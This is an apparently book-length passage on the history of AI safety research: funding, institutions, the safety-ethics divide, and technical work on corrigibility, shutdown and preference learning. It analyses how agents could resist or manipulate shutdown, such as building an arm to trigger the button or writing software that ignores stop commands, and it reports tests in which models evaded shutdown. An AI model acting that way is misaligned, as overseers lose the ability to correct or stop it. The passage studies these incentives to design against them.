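Sebastian Farquhar gives the best figures for the field as a whole in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to regard AI as a leading danger. Farquhar counted money in the year researchers spent it, not the year donors promised it.

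| Year | Estimated spending | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI, first involvement by companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Puerto Rico grants reach universities, companies hire |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres |

At the end of 2016, four organisations had about a dozen technical safety researchers between them. MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and Farquhar put OpenAI and Google Brain, a deep learning group at Google, at 0.5 to 1.5. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's guess of a hundred serious researchers that year can be right only if it includes university grantees, strategists and part-timers.

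Farquhar deliberately included only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the existential risk from superintelligence. His totals therefore exclude near-term policy work, aircraft software verification, and commercial research on making neural networks easier to inspect, however useful the results might be. A wider definition would have produced a much larger total and probably a lower growth rate, since much of that work was already under way in 2014.

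The figures for companies are the least reliable. Farquhar estimated from conversations how much time researchers spent on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost an employer $300,000 a year. If someone left a $30,000 job at a charity to do the same work at OpenAI, his estimate of the field's spending would rise by $270,000 even though the amount of work had not changed. Farquhar noted that several people had made such moves.

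His assumptions also imply that the field depended heavily on one round of grants. He assumed that grantees spent 37 per cent of their $7 million in 2016, or about $2.6 million. If he counted every grant in full, that was two-fifths of the year's total spending. Without that money, spending would have risen by about a fifth in 2016 instead of doubling. The Centre for Effective Altruism post warned of a funding cliff in 2018, when many of the academic grants would end.

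Donors went on to give far more. Wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into the movement over the following decade, through universities, charities and fellowships, according to *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

### The new groups

Several groups formed after the Puerto Rico conference, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). OpenAI, at first a non-profit, started in December 2015. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Russell, followed in August 2016, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in October 2016. Haydn Belfield worked at Cambridge's older Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was writing about colleagues, but the dates are not in dispute.

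The Cambridge centres brought philosophers and policy researchers together with scientists, and the older one studied other threats to humanity as well as AI. The Berkeley centre concentrated on technical research and, unlike MIRI, could train doctoral students, which mattered in a field short of supervisors. Farquhar noted that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent programme in 2016 and urged funders to develop senior researchers who could lead others.

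DeepMind and OpenAI offered higher salaries, and their safety researchers worked near the people building the most advanced learning systems, so they could turn an idea about reward into an experiment within weeks. But these researchers also came to depend on employers that mainly aimed to make AI more capable. La Nación reports that people with links to the AI safety movement founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the field's early members became AI developers whom others wanted to restrain.

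### Growth on paper

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) report in *AI safety* that publications in the field also increased significantly after 2015. They searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results was relevant.

Juric and colleagues used "AI safety" much more broadly than Farquhar did, to include ethics, policy, fairness, privacy and research on explaining a program's decisions. That last topic accounted for most of the growth. Reward hacking and safe interruption, which mattered more to the people at Puerto Rico, produced few papers, and some of that work appeared only on blogs. Interest in AI ethics had been rising steeply since 2010, well before the conference. Juric and colleagues also acknowledged that the number of places to publish had grown. Their count therefore confirms that research on the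 harms of AI expanded after 2015, but not that the letter or the grants caused this.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose work matched their safety keywords and none of their ethics keywords. Only 1,233 of these had written at least two of the papers, which is closer to what most people would mean by researchers in a field. That is still about a hundred times the dozen technical staff of 2016, although the definitions differ too much for an exact comparison.

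### Why safety and ethics research grew apart

The first new group on Belfield's list is Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, a research community concerned with how automated decisions treat people. It dates from December 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, and had no connection to it. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, followed in November 2016. Belfield treats all the listed groups as parts of one AI community that was pressing companies and governments to behave better. By the 2020s, few of the people involved would have described themselves as part of a single community.

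AI safety and AI ethics overlap a good deal. Suppose a company trains a program on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and the program learns to mark women down. Under the research priorities, this is a failure of validity, because the program meets its requirement, which was to imitate past decisions, but the requirement was wrong. A researcher in AI ethics would agree, but would also ask questions that a better objective would not answer: who decided to automate those decisions, how a rejected applicant can appeal, and whether the company should use such a program at all.

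This difference comes from the two fields' origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who asked what a future machine might do to humanity as a whole. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, whose scholars ask which groups of people a technology harms. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) add that ethics research gained momentum as systems already in use began to cause harm that researchers could document. Safety researchers had no superintelligence to examine, so they relied more on mathematics, thought experiments and small simulations.

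The 2015 research priorities mentioned privacy and warned that automation might widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. But they put privacy under law and ethics and inequality under economics, so a computer scientist who turned to the four technical questions would not have seen discrimination named. Funding reinforced the separation between AI safety and work on these social harms. Farquhar's definition of the safety field, which excluded anyone not explicitly working on superintelligence, reflected what many of the field's donors wanted to pay for. Each field soon had its own conferences and journals, and a doctoral student could finish a thesis in one without meeting anyone who worked in the other.

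Over time the researchers also came to disagree about priorities. Many in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It is hard to apply to funding in 2016, because $6.56 million was small by the standards of computer science and there is little reason to think that Musk would otherwise have spent his share on fairness. The argument is stronger for attention, because a warning from Hawking or Musk could get front-page coverage, which an audit of a hiring program seldom did. Some engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too general for anyone to know what to change in a program.

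Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They sorted 6,442 papers by keyword and built a network linking authors who had written together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one side. They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each side were connected by at most five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The two groups were therefore further apart than they would be by chance.

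The evidence for their most striking claim, that a few people connect the two fields, is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration is therefore a feature of the whole network and has little to do with safety and ethics. The separation is real, but 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. The papers date from 2020 onwards, so they are not evidence of when the separation began.

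### A small network

A related criticism is that too few people decided what counted as a problem in AI safety. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues, among others, as arguing that the field's close ties to effective altruism and the online rationalist community made its members think alike and exclude outsiders.

The records of 2015 partly support the critics. Dewey co-wrote the research priorities, helped the Future of Life Institute run the grant round, and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Jacob Steinhardt attended the conference, won a grant and advised Open Philanthropy. At least eight winners, including Bostrom, appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. Open Philanthropy itself counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community that would probably have done similar work anyway.

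A defender of the grants can answer that any new field starts with few people, and that those who understood the subject in 2015 were bound to know one another. The same count implies that most of the 37 grants went outside effective altruism. The winners at the conference included Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, then the presidents of the two main scientific bodies for AI, neither of whom owed the position to the movement. This is a fair answer to the charge that insiders kept the money for themselves, but it is less convincing on the choice of questions. The people who wrote the priorities and sat on the panel had already decided what a good proposal would be about, and a sociologist who studied hiring software might never have thought of applying.

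Bo and colleagues report that AI safety has since expanded in response to its critics to include more work on regulation and on how whole organisations fail. But in their survey of 93 researchers from both sides, those with technical backgrounds still tended to place less value on studies of real people and to collaborate less with other disciplines. Nearly all the respondents worked in North America or Europe. The team recruited many of them through a conference meant to bring the two sides together, so the survey may well understate how far apart the sides are.

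Events have also changed the views of some people who were once firmly on one side. The philosopher Seth Lazar used to argue that AI's immediate harms should come first, partly because he doubted that anyone would build a system able to damage civilisation by itself. In September 2026, according to La Nación, he told reporters that rogue AI agents might cause havoc within a year or two, though he still thought extinction was too great a leap.

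## Machines that accept being switched off, 2014–2016

The research priorities of 2015 called for work on machines that would not resist being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to disable its switch because its goal lay partly in the future, and instrumental convergence extends the point to most other goals. Stuart Russell put it more briefly: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. (Alexander Turner and colleagues later gave a formal argument that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges what it establishes.)

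Not every capable program has this problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent understands its situation and can copy itself to another server or make threats, its own goals also affect whether it shuts down.

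Between 2014 and 2016, researchers proposed three ways to remove a machine's incentive to resist being switched off. One would compensate the machine for shutting down, another would keep it from learning about interruptions, and the third would make it unsure what people want.

### Corrigibility

MIRI released the first of these papers on 18 October 2014 and described it in *New paper* (2014) as opening a new problem area. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute for a workshop held in Austin, Texas, three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference.

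Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, it should repair the damage or report it. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other systems. The four researchers thought that failing to meet these demands would be reason enough to abandon a project.

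They considered two obvious solutions and rejected both. One was to penalize the machine for deceiving people or blocking the switch, but the machine would look for a way around the penalty, as Omohundro had argued about such barriers. The researchers compared this solution to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

The other solution was to leave the machine uncertain about its utility function. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because the programmers told it to learn the wrong thing.

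### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues then reduced the problem to a single shutdown button. They wanted a case simple enough to analyze mathematically, and did not expect anyone to fit such buttons to real machines. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent shuts down on command, has no incentive to prevent or cause a button press, makes sure any agents it builds also obey, and otherwise does its normal work.

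The simplest combination uses the normal score if nobody presses the button and the shutdown score if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 20. The agent loses 80 points if the button is pressed, so it will try to prevent that. If shutting down is worth 500, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Setting both scores at 100 works only until circumstances change, for example if the agent wins the lottery and can then achieve much more by staying on.

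Armstrong had already suggested a remedy. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would simply try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility is:

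- normal score, if nobody presses the button
- shutdown score + correction, if somebody presses it

where

correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody presses

The agent calculates both expectations for each first action it might take. If the normal score is 100 and the shutdown score is 20, the correction is 80, so a press leaves the agent with 20 + 80 = 100 points, the same as without a press. If the lottery win raises the normal score to 1,000, the correction rises to 980. The agent will therefore not give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance of a press. It will still shut down after a press, because the correction is then a fixed amount that it receives whatever it does next, and shutting down earns it a higher shutdown score.

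### Why indifference was not enough

The correction also removes any reason to keep the shutdown system working. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command takes extra effort, which lowers the agent's score for normal work by one point. If the machines fail to stop after the button is pressed, the shutdown score falls to −1,000.

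| Software | Normal score | Shutdown score | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop on command | 99 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the command because they earn it 100 points instead of 99, whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction would cancel the penalty even if the programmers set it at a million points. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of the method avoided this failure but could make an agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

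The second failure arises because the agent, before it observes the button, behaves as if a press were impossible. Suppose it will get 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected normal score without a press is 10, and the correction guarantees the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

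A coin and a mechanical arm are harmless, but an agent without access to its button could get the same result by committing itself to act destructively after every disappointment, so that people would shut it down. If it expected people to shut it down after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, by considering what the arm would cause instead of what the absence of a press would indicate. The building-site problem seemed harder to them because it comes from the compensation itself. They also noted that "shut down" needs a definition. A machine that stops halfway through a construction project might endanger people nearby, while one that first dismantles its work might have to keep running for days.

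They concluded that nobody yet had a solution and that one might require giving up utility maximisation. Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection adapted indifference for agents that change their values as they learn.

### Interruptions during learning

Laurent Orseau, who had helped analyse the delusion box and was by then at Google DeepMind, took up a narrower question with Armstrong in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward, and asked how people could interrupt a reinforcement learning machine without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

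"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for outdoor work falls from 1 to 0.5. A robot that treats these shutdowns as part of its job will learn to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. By the same process, a robot could learn to disable its shutdown button.

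Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. After someone presses the button, the robot follows a separate set of instructions, such as "stop" or "step back from the cliff", as if it had chosen to. A learning method is safely interruptible if, in the long run, the robot's own choices are as good as they would be if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The definition lets the robot ignore some interruptions at first, because if it always obeyed at the same spot, it might never find out what lay beyond. The chance that an interruption takes effect then rises towards certainty.

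Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player, already passes this test because its target for an action relies on the estimate for the *best* next action. Sarsa, an otherwise similar method, uses the estimate for the next action that the agent *actually takes*. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to go outside. Once there, it could carry a box, with an estimated value of 10, or stand still, with a value of 0, and interruptions force it to stand still half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99:

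- Q-learning target for going outside = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- average Sarsa target for going outside = 0.99 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.95

If sorting boxes is worth 6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. A simple modification, Safe Sarsa, corrects this. When someone interrupts the robot, Safe Sarsa calculates the target using an action drawn from the robot's ordinary behaviour instead of the forced one, which brings the target back towards 9.9.

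Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lose reward. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI welcomed the paper as a new approach to corrigibility.

The counterexample is valid but covers only part of the problem. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out a robot that permanently destroys its button. An agent that ignores interruptions also has no reason to protect the button, much like an indifferent agent. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning method could be repaired so easily. They noted that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different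 solution, because a robot that stops at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, whose funders included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, wanted a machine to have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without being sure what that utility is. The team took this set-up from their work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the person switches the robot off, the robot gets evidence that its plan was bad, which it would not get if lightning cut its power.

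The robot moves first. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or refuse it. In an invented example, a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 0.7 probability that its owner wants them gone, which would make throwing them out worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that she wants to keep them, which would make it worth −10.

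- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to an owner who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot defers because the owner will stop it in exactly the cases where stopping is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

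People make mistakes, however. If the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever answer is right, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 4, the value of acting without asking, only while the owner's error rate, e, is below 0.3. The robot asks if she errs one time in ten, because deferring is then worth 6, but it throws out the papers without asking if she errs four times in ten, because deferring is then worth only 3. The break-even rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so a robot that was 99 per cent sure she wanted the papers gone would defer only if she erred less than one time in a hundred.

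A robot is sometimes right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. In their own model, people err more often when little is at stake. But a machine that can resist in this way becomes harder to correct as it grows more confident. Designers cannot just program in extra doubt, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but did not show that uncertainty is enough.

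The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

The drug example in "Corrigibility" points to a more serious weakness. Suppose the designers wrongly make the robot certain that its owner wants the papers gone. Acting at once then appears worth 10 and deferring 10 − 10e, so the robot has no reason to ask anyone who might err. Uncertainty makes a robot correctable about what its designers left open. An off switch is needed most when the designers were wrong about something they thought they had settled, and the off-switch game gives little protection in that case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such mistakes to future work.

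### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and cancelling the job is worth 0.

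| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system. So the best assistant bypasses the switch half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

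Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the user has all the information it has. But they also found cases in which giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less. Limited communication between the two can have the same effect. Although the bypass in the example benefits the user, someone who cannot see the code would find it hard to tell this kind of bypass from a harmful one.

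### Shutdown theorems and ranked goals

Holtman (2019) addressed the failures of indifference in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. He designed a safety layer that gives a utility maximiser an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. He proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but forces in a hostile universe might be strong enough to break it.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, proved three theorems about a broader class of agents than expected utility maximisers. According to the first, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

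The second theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Suppose a robot is indifferent between shutting down now and making 100 more sandwiches. If it prefers 101 sandwiches to 100, it must also prefer 101 to shutting down, and it will act to prevent shutdown whenever it can make that many.

The third theorem concerns how much an agent values future points. Suppose disabling the button loses the agent 5 points now but saves it 10 at the next step. An agent that values the next step's points at 40 per cent of present ones will leave the button alone, because the saving is worth only 4 points to it. At 90 per cent, the saving is worth 9 points, so the agent will disable the button. But an agent has to value future points highly to do any long job well.

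Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to solutions, since a safe agent must break at least one of their conditions. He later proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. A robot of this kind would prefer 101 sandwiches to 100 over the same afternoon, but would have no preference between a short afternoon and a long one, however many sandwiches the long one offered. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small simulated mazes. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

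David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that this makes the agents bad at their work. An ordinary agent would extend the game to collect more coins, but these agents would end it early about half the time, even if the extra coins were worth far more. The objection is correct, but some such loss seems unavoidable, because an agent that values extra time for its work has a reason to stay switched on. People have to decide how much performance to give up for this protection.

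Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, proved in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment where an agent can shut down for zero reward, rewire its own reward to a higher value, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function wrongly scores as positive. He therefore used five rewards, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

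In the earlier papers' example, this robot would wait for its owner even if she erred four times in ten. That makes it more obedient than the robot in the off-switch game, but not necessarily more helpful. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on balance requires an overseer who switches the machine off whenever she expects its action to do more harm than stopping. He extended the guarantee to longer tasks and set a limit on the probability of failure when the machine learns the five rewards imperfectly. He also proved that no general method can decide whether a machine will stay corrigible after an attacker has modified it. Engineers would still have to teach a machine what counts as truthful or reversible, and it could still do whatever their definitions failed to rule out. Soares and colleagues had warned of the same problem with penalties.

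*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person. Its title refers to uncertainty about what people want, missing preferences like those of Thornley's agents, and utilities ranked so that no amount of a lower one outweighs a higher one.

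Thorstad doubts the theorems show that shutdown is difficult when it matters most. In Thornley's model, nobody has yet asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent with some concern for people would take it into account. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning and has the same limitation, because corrigibility was meant to protect people from machines whose concern for them had gone wrong. But Thorstad is right that a machine with many mistaken goals could still respond to a desperate warning. In recent tests, some leading models evaded shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions often prevented this. Thorstad notes that all sides consider the evidence highly limited.

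## Machines that learn human preferences, 2014–2016

The robot in the off-switch game does not disable its off switch because it is unsure what its owner wants, but the game does not cover how the robot could find out. Writing the goal down in advance is unreliable because it is easy to leave something out. Between 2014 and 2016, several researchers looked for ways a machine could use people's behaviour or judgements to infer what they want.

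### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers already had a method to build on, called inverse reinforcement learning. It works out which reward function would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for inferring the reward function. They thought the method might help machines learn skills from experts, and help scientists find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to maximise.

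Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter always walks to work along a main road, which takes ten minutes, rather than through the park, which takes twelve. She may want to save time, like the shop windows, or dislike the dogs in the park. A reward function that gives zero points for everything also fits, because it makes every route equally good. The differences matter when circumstances change. If the city opens an eight-minute route across the park, a robot should recommend it to her only if she chose the main road to save time.

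Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out the one that gives zero for everything. Later algorithms allowed for random lapses as well, by assuming that people usually, but not always, make the better choice:

probability of a choice = e^(value of that choice) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all the choices

If the commuter loses one point for every minute of travel, the road scores −10 and the park −12, and the formula predicts that she will take the road on about 88 per cent of days. Occasionally walking through the park is no longer inconsistent with valuing her time.

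Watching a person in more varied environments also helps. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that if people choose with this kind of randomness, an observer who sees them act in sufficiently different environments can recover their reward function, apart from a constant. This works only if their lapses are random.

### A game with a shared payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot. First, a robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have some. Second, the method assumes that she acts as though no robot were there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would explain the steps, show it where she keeps the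 spare coffee, and let it try.

The Berkeley team therefore described the situation as a game played by a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose their actions, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity that only the human knows, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value of that quantity. Dewey's value learner also weighed several candidate goals, but in this game the evidence comes from a person who benefits from making the goal clear. Both players receive more reward if the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program these behaviors.

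In the team's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth t to the human and a staple is worth 1 − t. The robot considers every value of t between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If t is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
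|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she wanted many more. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's.

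If the person makes two staples, the total value is 92 × (1 − t). Two paperclips lead to a total of 92 × t, and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. The person should therefore make two staples when t is below 41/92 (about 0.446), two paperclips when t is above 51/92 (about 0.554), and one of each in between. A robot that sees the person make two staples can infer that t is between 0 and 41/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot should then act as if t were the average of the values it still considers possible. Here that average is about 0.22, so the robot makes 90 staples.

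The example proves that the best demonstration is not always what an expert would do when working alone. But averaged over all values of t, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in this game have a strong enough preference that the obvious choice is also the informative one.

### Solving the game

Games between partners with different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In this game, the payoff is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their rules. The robot only needs to remember its current probabilities for the possible payoffs. For example, a world with 100 states and ten possible payoffs has only 1,000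 combinations for the coordinator to track.

Even so, at every step the coordinator has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for each possible payoff. With five actions and ten payoffs, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, rules. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. They could then solve larger games, in which the human still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

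"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the value of teaching on a simulated grid. In the first half of each game, the human steered the robot along a path from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot started at a random place and had to find its way to the rewards on its own. Either three or ten landmarks determined how good each square was. Each landmark had a positive or negative weight that only the human knew.

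The team compared two ways of steering. The "expert" simply collected as much reward as possible, so on a map with two good areas it went straight to the better one and stayed there. The robot learned where the best area was and little else. The "instructive" demonstrator visited both areas. It chose its path by this score:

reward along the path − η × (difference between the path's features and the features of ideal behaviour)²

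The features of a path record how much time it spends near each landmark, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be informative.

Across 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, instructive demonstrations gave the robot a more accurate idea of the rewards and helped it collect more of them afterwards. On two of the three measures, the advantage was greatest when there were only three landmarks to teach. The robot did best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, many different sets of weights predicted the same path.

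In this experiment, a program played the human and calculated which demonstrations to give based on how the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that designers cannot program both players in reality. They did not address how a person and a robot would come to understand each other's signals, leaving that for later work. They also assumed that the human knows exactly what she wants and that her preferences never change.

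### Doughnuts and false beliefs

People sometimes act on mistaken information or do things they regret. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program would infer that someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit values smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used one of the Future of Life Institute's grants to build a program that could reach a different conclusion.

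They borrowed a model of temptation from psychology, in which people divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, such a person compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she compares 100/31 ≈ 3.2 with 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and prefers to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the $100.

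In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the shop instead. Suppose a doughnut gives her 10 points of pleasure on arrival and 5 points of regret one step later, while the café gives her 6 points on arrival and 6 more one step later. She discounts each amount by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until she receives it. When the shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 5/5 = 1.5 to her and the café 6/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.9, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 5/2 = 7.5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

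The program models many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation, foresight and random error. It calculates how likely each would be to walk the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible person is. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, for example, the program allows for the possibility that she wanted noodles but didn't know the shop was closed. In one test, the program was given a record of somebody choosing doughnuts twice and the café once, and it calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as random error.

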